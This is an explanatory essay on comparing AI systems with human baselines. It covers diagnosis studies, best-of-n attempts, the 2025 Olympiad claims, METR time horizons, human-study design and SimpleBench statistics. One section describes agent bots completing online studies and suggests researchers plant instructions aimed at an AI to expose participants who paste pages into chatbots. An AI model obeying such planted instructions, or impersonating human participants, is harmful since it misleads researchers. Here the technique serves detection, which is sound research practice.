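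The physicians were also all generalists, and they worked alone. In practice, they would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the right comparison is an individual physician or a hospital team. Their study supports the claim that the system diagnoses rare and difficult diseases far better than a generalist working from memory. It doesn't show how the system compares with normal medical care. It also can't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose disease in healthy people, because every patient in the test had a disease notable enough to publish.

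People may not use much time even when a study sets no limit. The physicians had no time limit but spent an average of only 11.8 minutes per case. The researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as they could, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

Srivastava and colleagues, by contrast, let people use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a flexible four-hour limit. The researchers compared these people's results with successful attempts by Opus 4.8 working alone. Averaged over the seven tasks, the people scored about 58% and the model about 54%. With only two people per task, this difference is too small to show which did better.

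Because both sides had the same model, the comparison mainly measures what a person adds to it. People were better at finding out what the customer wanted, obtaining 83% of the relevant requirements from a simulated customer, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. The study would need a third group to measure how people would do without AI.

Both rules can be right, depending on the purpose of the comparison. Taking away reference tools suits a test of who knows more medicine. Letting people use AI suits a company deciding whether to give a job to an AI system alone, because the company's real alternative is an employee with an AI assistant. A baseline of unaided people would overstate the system's value to that company.

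### One attempt or the best of many

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each try. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of solving it at least once in five independent tries. A person who solves it half the time would do better than the model if each had one try, but worse if only the model had five. If both had five, the person would again do better, with a 97% chance.

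A model that averages 30% on single tries would solve 83% of the problems within five tries if each try at each problem had an independent 30% chance of success. But if the model always solves the same 30% of the problems and never the others, it will still have solved only 30% after five tries. Researchers therefore have to measure the gain from repeated attempts instead of calculating it from the average score. People's attempts are not independent either, because they remember what they tried before.

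The result also depends on who picks the final answer from the five. If the researchers check all five against the key and count any success, they give the model help that it would not have in real use. If the model has to choose, and picks a correct answer 70% of the time when there is one, its success rate is 0.83 × 0.7, or 58%. If it picks at random, its success rate is 30%, the same as with one attempt. The full 83% is realistic only when correct answers can be identified reliably, for example by a program that checks mathematical proofs.

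TasteVal handles multiple attempts well. Models and experts can produce many solutions and score each on one set of data, but they must choose their final entry without seeing its score on the hidden test data. Nori and colleagues also had their system choose its own final answer. In its most accurate version, several simulated panels of doctors worked on each case and another panel picked the final diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 85.5%. The average cost rose from $4,735 to $7,184 because the researchers counted the tests ordered by every panel.

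Repeated attempts can also measure reliability. Srivastava and colleagues had each model build three agents for every task and counted the lowest of the three scores on each test item. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent try would succeed on all three tries 2.7% of the time and on at least one 66% of the time. Counting the lowest score suits a customer who will get one agent and needs it to work. Comparing that score with a person's only attempt would be unfair, and the researchers used average scores for their human comparison.

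### The conditions of the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

All these choices mattered in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems and earning 35 of 42 points. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that what an AI system can do varies enormously with the resources it gets and with how people report the results.

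Human contestants at the IMO work alone with pen and paper, and have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. In posts reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Tao imagines a team leader who changes these conditions. The leader might allow several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let the students use textbooks and computers. The six students might work on the same problem together, or each write a solution so that the leader can submit the best one. If no solution is good enough, the leader might quietly withdraw the team. A student who would struggle to win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these conditions.

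Some of the AI entries worked under different conditions from the human contestants. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl notes that some companies needed the questions in a form their systems could read and then took days to solve them. The two gold-medal entries stayed closer to the rules. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its model worked entirely in ordinary language, and OpenAI reported that its model had the same two sessions as the students, without tools or internet access.

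The same four and a half hours can contain very different amounts of work. Google's model explored several solutions in parallel, and a hundred copies of a model running for one session would do 450 hours of work. Google had also given its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints. If the model could consult these during the exam, it had help that students were not allowed. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, but according to Scientific American he said the organisation could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies had used and whether people had helped.

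*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they barely affect the main conclusion, because most of these advantages would not help 99.99% of high school students, who would still almost always score zero. Five tries raise a 1% chance of solving a problem to only 5%, but raise a 30% chance to 83%. Since extra attempts mainly help those who are already close, the results were strong evidence for claim (a), that the models could solve Olympiad problems. They were much weaker evidence for ranking the models among the contestants, many of whom might also have won gold with a few more tries.

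Tao declined to comment on self-reported results from companies that had not disclosed their methods before the competition. This rule is sensible because, without advance disclosure, companies can leave unsuccessful attempts unreported. If ten companies enter and only the two that win gold announce their results, the public hears about two successes but not the other eight attempts.

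## Using human working time as the measure of difficulty

Time limited what contestants could do at the Olympiad, but METR uses it to rate how hard a task is. A task that takes skilled people four hours counts as a four-hour task, however fast a machine does it. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It usually finishes them much faster than a person would, and the horizon does not measure how long it can work unattended.

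Human working time can measure a huge range of ability on one scale, from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take them days. On most benchmarks, old models score close to 0% and new ones close to 100%, which hides how far apart they are. The accuracy of the time scale, however, depends on METR's figures for how long people take.

### From timed attempts to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method for METR. They used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. A three-second task is to pick the right kind of file from four names. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. The calculation has four steps:

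1. Skilled people attempt each task, and the researchers take the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, this is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes. The ordinary mean would be 70.
2. The AI system attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which describes how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
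4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b log₂ t)))

Here P is the system's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. The number a rises with the system's ability, and b is how quickly its chance of success falls with each doubling of task length. P is 50% when a − b log₂ t is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

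Suppose a model succeeds in 92% of its attempts at 4-minute tasks, 77% at 16 minutes, 50% at 64 minutes and 23% at 256 minutes. The curve through these points has a = 3.6 and b = 0.6, so the 50% horizon is 2^(3.6/0.6) = 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The success rate is 80% when log₂ t is (3.6 − ln 4)/0.6, or about 3.7, so the 80% horizon is only about 13 minutes. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 80% horizons were also about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

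A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

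Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against the models' release dates and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes.

### Whose working time it is

Most of the people METR timed were contractors. They had about five years' experience on average, and the majority had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR paid them $50–100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25–150 an hour for finishing successfully and quickly. METR's own employees did the tasks that take under a minute.

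Witkin objects that people paid by the hour earn more by working slowly, and that only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. Suppose someone on $100 an hour could finish a task in two hours or stretch it to three. The extra hour earns a certain $100. The speed bonus was the hourly rate times the average time on the task, or about $200, but a person with a one-in-three chance of winning it can expect only $67. Some contractors could therefore earn more by working slowly, unless they had other work to do. If people did slow down, METR's human times are too long, and so are the models' horizons.

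Familiarity with the code makes a much larger difference to how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues compared how long people took to fix five real problems in one of METR's own software projects. Contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintain it. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

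METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If a model had a ten-hour horizon on repairs like these, a maintainer would need between 33 minutes and two hours for the ten-hour repairs. The ten-hour figure would be right for a firm choosing between the model and a freelancer, but a firm that wants to replace the maintainer would need the shorter times. Dividing every published horizon by 18 would be a mistake, because five problems are a small sample and METR designed most of its other tasks to need little knowledge of a particular project.

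General knowledge also affects how long people take. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a certain kind of network connection. A model has probably retained much of this information from training, so part of the human time measures looking things up, which may not be an obstacle for the model.

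### Failed attempts and estimated times

Only successful attempts count towards the human time. For HCAST, the set that supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute, METR kept 286 of about 460 attempts. METR explained in a January 2026 note that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It had also encouraged them to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time.

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up after six. The geometric mean of the three successes is two hours. Counting the fourth attempt as six hours, which is less than that person would have needed to finish, raises the mean to 2.6 hours. Leaving out failures therefore lowers the models' horizons, whereas slow contractors would raise them.

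When a task has no usable timings, METR relies on an expert's estimate, as it did for 21 tasks (about 12%) in the original set. METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks in the larger set have estimated times. According to the January note, these include most of the longer tasks, the ones that matter for the newest models.

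In March 2026, METR found that about 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at ten hours could therefore easily take anywhere from 2.5 to 40 hours.

### How much the results depend on the human times

METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves moved much more. The table combines these results with those of METR's March note:

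| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider | ErnestScribbler |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | ErnestScribbler |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% longer | ErnestScribbler |
| Correct for random error in task lengths | Perhaps 30% shorter for the strongest models, with anything from 0 to 60% possible | METR |
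| Fit a different kind of curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models | METR |
| Leave out tasks that are public | Mostly within 5–10%, but 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6 | METR |

The formula shows why the doubling time is stable. If the true human times are all half what METR recorded, *a* in the earlier example falls from 3.6 to 3.0, and the horizon falls from 64 minutes to 32. But every other model's horizon halves too, so the time between doublings stays the same.

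Random errors in METR's estimates of task length don't cancel out for the strongest models. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, and those tasks largely determine the result for a model whose horizon is near the top of the range.

Because of the shape of the fitted logistic curve, improving a model's record can lower its time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. The data included too few long tasks to do much to correct this.

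METR's published margins of error were wide. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the central figure of 12 hours literally. A buyer can therefore infer almost nothing from a 20% difference between two models' horizons.

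### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others. The new version predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the original formula did.

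For tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, their curve is nearly flat, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 3-minute one. Elsewhere the curve is close to METR's straight line. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly affects systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4, whose horizon is 4 minutes by METR's method.

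One possible cause is the time people spend on things other than the task. In METR's recordings of 5- to 15-minute tasks, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took 25% to 75% of the time. If a 4-minute task and a 12-minute task differ mainly in the length of their instructions, they may be equally easy for a model that reads almost instantly.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their model also gives each system a general ability score, and after rescaling, these scores rise over time almost exactly as METR's horizons do. But they warn that the relationship between human working time and difficulty could become unusually flat or steep again for tasks longer than those tested so far. If it were flat between 40 and 400 hours, a small improvement in a model would look like a tenfold leap.

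### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its set contained too few tasks that long. It published a new version on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

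The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year, compared with about 3.3-fold when it doubled every seven months.

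At the earlier rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 would have grown to about eight hours by November 2026, a fifth of a working week. An error of 2.3 times is too small to explain a fivefold difference, so progress has very probably sped up. How much it has sped up depends on the lengths of the new tasks, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as estimates. METR's estimates for the older tasks were often wrong by a factor of two or more.

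Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. Having two people complete each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours of work and cost METR $200,000–400,000 at its earlier hourly rates, not counting bonuses or failed attempts.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did much worse on these. In one, the models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Neither task has an answer that a program can check, which makes it harder for developers to train models on such work.

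These results limit what a horizon can predict. A researcher might need a day to design a useful test and another day to fix a difficult bug. The two tasks are equally hard by METR's measure, but a model that usually fixes the bug may fail every time it tries to design the test.

### Can poor baselines still give a good trend?

Witkin concludes that METR's graph "cannot be saved". The case against the absolute length of the time horizons is strong. METR has about three successful timings per task, from a small group who are not representative of software engineers and often lacked experience with the kind of task they were given. The tasks are also tidier than real work. Kwa and colleagues rated them for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment, and found that each additional kind lowered success by about 8 percentage points. No model they tested succeeded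 more than 30% of the time on the messier half.

Kwa and colleagues give the usual reply that the trend matters more than the level. Even if every human time were wrong by a factor of ten, the horizon would still double at the same rate. One reader of Witkin's article agreed with much of the criticism but argued that the exact values hardly matter if growth is exponential.

Witkin accepts that this would hold if the errors were the same for all tasks, but argues that they are not. An expert may be only slightly faster than a newcomer on a short task but many times faster on a long one. In that case, METR overstates the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, and therefore overstates growth. ErnestScribbler points to a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, its recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true growth is faster.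 METR has not published enough data to test this.

The effect of such a bias depends on the period over which the trend is measured. The longest of METR's original tasks is about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. Suppose the horizon appears to grow 10,000-fold in 93 months, which is 13.3 doublings of seven months each. If METR has overstated the length of the longest tasks sixfold relative to the shortest, the real growth is about 1,700-fold, or 10.7 doublings of 8.7 months each. The sixfold error would therefore lengthen the doubling time by only about a quarter.

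Over a short period, a smaller error can distort the estimated growth rate much more. Between February and November 2025, the horizon rose from 59 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, a doubling every 3.9 months. If the five-hour tasks really took half as long as METR estimated, but its estimates for the one-hour tasks were correct, the doubling time would be seven months, the same as before. METR acknowledges this problem in its January note and credits the point to Tom Cunningham, a researcher there. Baselines this weak are good enough to establish exponential growth over several years, but not to show reliably whether it sped up within a single year.

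Witkin also objects that METR never calculated confidence intervals for the human times, and argues that they would be enormous with so few timings per task. When ErnestScribbler's later analysis included the uncertainty in the human times, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. This answers the concern about too few timings, but not the one about whom METR recruited, because a bias that all the contractors share doesn't show up in the spread between their times.

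The trend may also fail to hold outside METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, horizons based on METR's method are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure these models directly, so Naam derived their horizons from another index of ability. If the companies rate tasks by how long their own experienced staff take, the 5- to 18-fold gap between newcomers and maintainers could explain much of the difference. That would still leave a factor of about two to eight, which messier tasks could plausibly explain.

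Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A difference in whose time the companies count explains this less easily, because a constant factor does not change the growth rate. Four months is a short period, but the slower growth challenges the trend more seriously than the quality of METR's baselines does. In support of the trend, Kwa and colleagues found that success rates up to early 2025 rose about as fast on their messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

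The evidence therefore supports the claim that horizons on self-contained software tasks with checkable answers have grown exponentially for years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this growth rate, not any one model's horizon, to estimate whether AI could speed up its own development. Claims about the level, such as "this model can do a week's work", are much less well supported. They could be wrong by a factor of two or three even for newcomers doing METR's kind of task, and by far more for experienced staff. The level also varies between fields. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

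An error in the level of a model's time horizon matters less for predicting when models will reach a given horizon than for deciding what a model can do now. If a horizon is 18 times too long for a particular job, it must double another 4.2 times to reach the stated length, which would take 15 months at the current rate. But a manager who replaces an experienced maintainer today because a model has a 40-hour horizon may get a model that succeeds only half the time on jobs the maintainer finishes in a little over two hours.

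## Running the human study and calculating the gap

Most doubts about METR's human times concern how METR recruited people, how it paid them and which attempts it counted. Every human baseline depends on such decisions, and few AI researchers are trained to make them. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) offers them a guide.

Cowley and colleagues wrote their paper because published human scores often come with very little information about the people tested. For example, some models had exceeded the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, but Cowley and colleagues found that the publications behind that comparison left out information such as the number of participants, how the researchers recruited them and how much their scores varied. Another claim, that a program classified images better than people, was based on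 a single person's results.

They advise allowing for the mental differences between people and machines, giving both the same items, and otherwise following normal practice in experimental psychology. They demonstrate this with a study of learning from one example. Participants saw five examples each of five kinds of computer-generated object, then one example of a sixth kind, and had to sort new objects into the six kinds. The objects were meaningless shapes labelled with letters, so earlier experience was little help, and blurred pictures of the examples reduced the demand on memory. On the easy items, people got 95% right for the familiar kinds and 96% for the new one, while an image classifier got 93% and 54%.

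### From the pilot to the final sample

A pilot with a few people shows whether they understand the instructions, whether the task tires them and how long it takes. Cowley and colleagues also used their pilot to set the pay. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs that pays by the task, so they chose a rate that came to about $15 an hour at the pilot participants' speed.

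How participants are paid affects how they work. Paying by the task rewards hurrying, while paying by the hour rewards working slowly, as it may have done for METR's contractors. A bonus for correct answers encourages effort but also makes cheating more profitable.

Screening questions establish whether participants belong to the reference group and what they have seen before. Cowley and colleagues excluded anyone who had done one of their laboratory's tasks. They also suggest recruiting workers who have completed many earlier jobs with a high approval rate. This filter probably finds more careful people, but it also selects those with the most practice at online experiments, so a team that uses it should ask about that practice. Questions about particular items should come after the test, because asking people beforehand whether they know the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, warns them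 to expect a trick.

Attention checks are meant to catch people who answer without reading. In the one-example study, 10% of the trials were attention checks or easy items with a clear answer. But people may fail easy items because they lack ability. Suppose 100 people take a test, and the 15 who fail the easy items average 50% while the other 85 average 80%. The human baseline is 75.5% if everyone is included and 80% if the 15 are excluded, so a model that scores 78% beats the baseline only if they are included. An instruction such as "choose the third answer here" is a better check because it requires little besides reading.

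Dropouts can raise the baseline in the same way. If 20 of 100 people give up on a hard test and the 80 who finish average 75%, the average for all 100 would be 70% if those who left would have scored 50%, and 65% if they would have scored 25%, the expected result of guessing among four options. Researchers should report how many people started and calculate the average under more than one assumption about how the dropouts would have scored.

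The number of people needed depends on how precise the baseline has to be:

n ≈ (1.96 × s/E)²

Here s is the standard deviation of people's scores and E is the acceptable margin of error. If s is 10 points, a margin of 3 points requires about 43 people and a margin of 2 points requires about 96. Cowley and colleagues kept 134 people after quality checks, and 50 of them answered each trial.

Each of these decisions can move the baseline by several points, so a team that makes them after seeing the scores can end up choosing the version that suits its claim, perhaps without noticing. The usual protection is a dated public plan that fixes the number of participants, the exclusion rules, the main measure and the analysis before anyone takes part. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial with about 4,000 participants, examines the level of pay among other causes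 of AI use. Its registered plan specifies how the researchers will combine keystrokes, mouse movements, pasting, browser tab switching and other signs into measures of AI use.

### Participants who secretly use AI

A human baseline is supposed to show what people can do, but online participants may be passing on a chatbot's answers. The result is then a mixture:

baseline = (1 − u) × score of people alone + u × score of people with AI

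Participants who use AI can distort the human baseline. Suppose people average 70% alone and 90% with a chatbot. If 5% of participants use one, the baseline rises to 71%. If 40% do, it rises to 78%, and a model that scores 75% would appear to lose to people even though it beats people working alone. If the researchers chose the questions because chatbots fail them, participants who copy a chatbot's answers lower the baseline instead.

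The problem appeared soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated an earlier text-summarising task on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that recognises machine-written text. Summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot, and they warned that the figure might not apply to other tasks.

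*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reported signs of AI use in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies. Some participants submitted sentences such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". The paper also cites an experiment in which up to 24% of workers used AI even though the researchers had asked them not to.

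More recent evidence shows that how often participants use AI to answer depends heavily on the platform. In a series of surveys with 250 people, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found AI-assisted answers in under 10% of responses on Prolific, which specialises in research, and in over 80% on Mechanical Turk. With so few people, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be sampling error.

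For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to the studies they had completed. They concluded that AI-assisted submissions are rare and come mostly from a few workers. The true rate could be higher, because ChatGPT histories do not show the use of other chatbots and people who share their histories may have less to hide. The researchers also found that AI-assisted submissions are routinely approved for payment, so a high approval rate, which Cowley and colleagues suggested as a sign of reliability in 2022, is a poor filter for AI use.

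Programs that complete a whole study without a person are a separate threat. Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, reports that the company, which has an interest in the result, tested 5,200 participants from ten platforms and detected such agents in at most 1% of cases outside Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) puts the rate on Mechanical Turk at 16%, but the flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripts. The low rates elsewhere may not last, because *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* shows that bots made by prompting alone can complete three typical experiments.

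Xu and Malkin tried asking participants not to use AI and disabling copy and paste. These measures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data, perhaps because someone who wanted to paste an answer is likely to write a careless one instead. They recommend recording keystrokes and including instructions aimed at an AI, which may expose a participant who copies the whole page into a chatbot. Keystrokes reveal little on multiple-choice tests, where participants only click, so researchers have to rely on signs such as tab switching and response times, or supervise people in person, as ARC Prize did for its games.

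Excluding everyone who looks suspicious also removes honest participants. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants use AI, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of honest people. It flags 40 AI users and about 48 honest participants, so more than half of those excluded did nothing wrong. If the detector most often flags honest people who answer quickly, the exclusions remove some of the best performers. Researchers should state the exclusion rule in the study plan beforehand and report the baseline with and without the flagged participants.

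### The nine people behind SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning and includes many trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. The SimpleBench team reports a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people without specialist knowledge. Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The team originally presented this on its site as a win for people but has since crossed out that claim.

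The team describes the sample as small, and an interval shows how much this matters. For n people, the 95% interval around the average is:

average ± t × s/√n

The factor t, which is 2.31 for nine people, allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few. Assuming individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin is 2.31 × 10/√9, or 7.7 points. People like these nine could therefore average anywhere from 76.0% to 91.4%, and because that range includes 81.9%, a model with that score cannot be ranked below them.

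Chance alone would produce much of that assumed spread. Each person answered only 25 randomly chosen questions, according to *SimpleBench* (2026), an article by the browser company Tabbit. If nine people each had an 83.7% chance of answering any given question correctly, their scores would still have a standard deviation of √(0.837 × 0.163/25), or 7.4 points. Even with this smaller standard deviation, the margin is 5.7 points, and 81.9% is still well inside the interval.

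Nine people are also too few to show when models passed the human average on SimpleBench. In November 2025, the best model on the leaderboard was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with 76.4%. By September 2026, according to Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6%. With a standard deviation of 10, both scores fall within the uncertainty interval around the human average.

### Uncertainty from people and from items

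A larger group of people would make that baseline more precise, but the questions are a sample too. A claim about "everyday reasoning" covers far more than 213 questions, and another set might have suited the model better or worse. If people's average and the model's score both matter, the standard error of the gap is roughly:

√(sₚ²/nₚ + s_d²/nᵢ)

Here nₚ is the number of people and sₚ is the standard deviation of their scores. nᵢ is the number of items, and s_d is the standard deviation across items of the difference between the model's result and people's success rate.

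That difference varies less when both sides answer the same items. Suppose the model's results vary between items with a standard deviation of 40 points and people's success rates with one of 25. If the items that are hard for people also tend to be hard for the model, with a correlation of 0.5, then s_d is √(40² + 25² − 2 × 0.5 × 40 × 25), or 35. With separate sets of items the last term disappears and the figure is 47. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10, the margins of error are:

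| People | Items | Same items for both sides? | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | No, 100 for each side | ±9.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | Yes | ±7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | Yes | ±6.9 points |
| 100 | 400 | Yes | ±3.9 points |

Recruiting ten times as many people barely reduces the margin of error here, while quadrupling the number of items nearly halves it. When few people take a long test, adding people can help more than adding items.

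Researchers can also make the confidence interval for human accuracy too narrow by using the number of answers as the sample size instead of the number of people. Cowley and colleagues report 94.6% accuracy on easy items of the familiar kinds, with an interval from 94.3% to 94.8%. That is about as narrow as 30,000 independent answers would give, but the answers came from 134 people, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. If those people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin of error would be about 0.8 points instead of 0.25. This hardly matters for their main result, since people were 41 points ahead of the classifier on the new kind of object, but it could change the conclusion of a closer comparison.

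The corresponding mistake for AI systems is to count repeated runs as separate participants. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, gave a test to six chatbots 20 times each and treated the results as 120 "artificial students". Twenty runs of one chatbot are closer to one student taking the test 20 times. They help support claims about that chatbot by showing how consistent its results are, but the sample for claims about chatbots in general is still six models from three companies. *CogBattery* (2026), a study of 54 models on human cognitive tasks, checks one of its analyses by using a single average for each of the 23 model families, so that families with more models don't get more weight.

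### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

If the gap between a model and people isn't statistically significant, the two may be equal, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Microsoft's 2018 definition of human parity in translation counted the lack of a significant difference as parity, which makes parity easier to reach with a small study.

Showing equality requires an equivalence test. The researchers first state a margin, the largest gap that they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% interval for the gap and conclude that the two sides are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.)

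On SimpleBench, the gap between Claude Fable and people is −1.8 points. With nine people and a standard deviation of 10, the 90% interval runs from −8.0 to +4.4, so the study shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence within a margin of 3 points. If 400 people had produced the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from −2.6 to −1.0. The model would then be significantly below people, but the gap would be small enough to count as equivalent.

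These calculations apply to the 213 questions in the test. Generalising to other questions of the same kind would widen the intervals, as the table shows.

The choice of margin can decide the result. With a margin of 10 points, even the study of nine people would establish equivalence. The margin should therefore depend on how the result will be used. A firm that can tolerate three extra errors in a hundred has a reason to choose 3 points, and it should say so before it sees the scores.

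### Whether a question measures the same thing in both groups

Even a precise gap may be hard to interpret if the test measures one thing in people and something else in models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that researchers should check for measurement invariance before they read a model's score as a human trait. A test has this property if test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

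F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait, g for the group, and F for the distribution of answers. Researchers cannot observe the trait directly, so they usually test whether the answers relate to one another in the same way in both groups.

Comparing average scores on a personality questionnaire can hide a model's failure. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The second statement is scored in reverse, so its 4 becomes a 2, and the average is 3. Human averages in one reference sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66, so a study could report no significant difference between the model and people, even though the model agreed with both of two opposite statements. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that language models answer this way. Their agreement with statements of one kind correlated positively with their agreement with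 the opposite statements (between 0.61 and 0.81), whereas in people the correlations were negative (between −0.69 and −0.82).

For tests with right and wrong answers, the standard check is for differential item functioning, which means that test-takers from two groups with the same overall ability have different chances on a particular item. Zeinfeld and colleagues looked for it in a chemistry test of 22 questions taken by 931 students. For each question, they fitted an equation, which without its interaction term is:

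log odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × score on the other questions + b₂ × group

The group variable is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot, so b₂ measures how much the question favours chatbots over students with the same score on the rest of the test. If b₂ is 1.1, the chatbot's odds of answering correctly are about three times the student's, so a student's 50% chance corresponds to a 75% chance for the chatbot. The full equation also lets this advantage change with ability.

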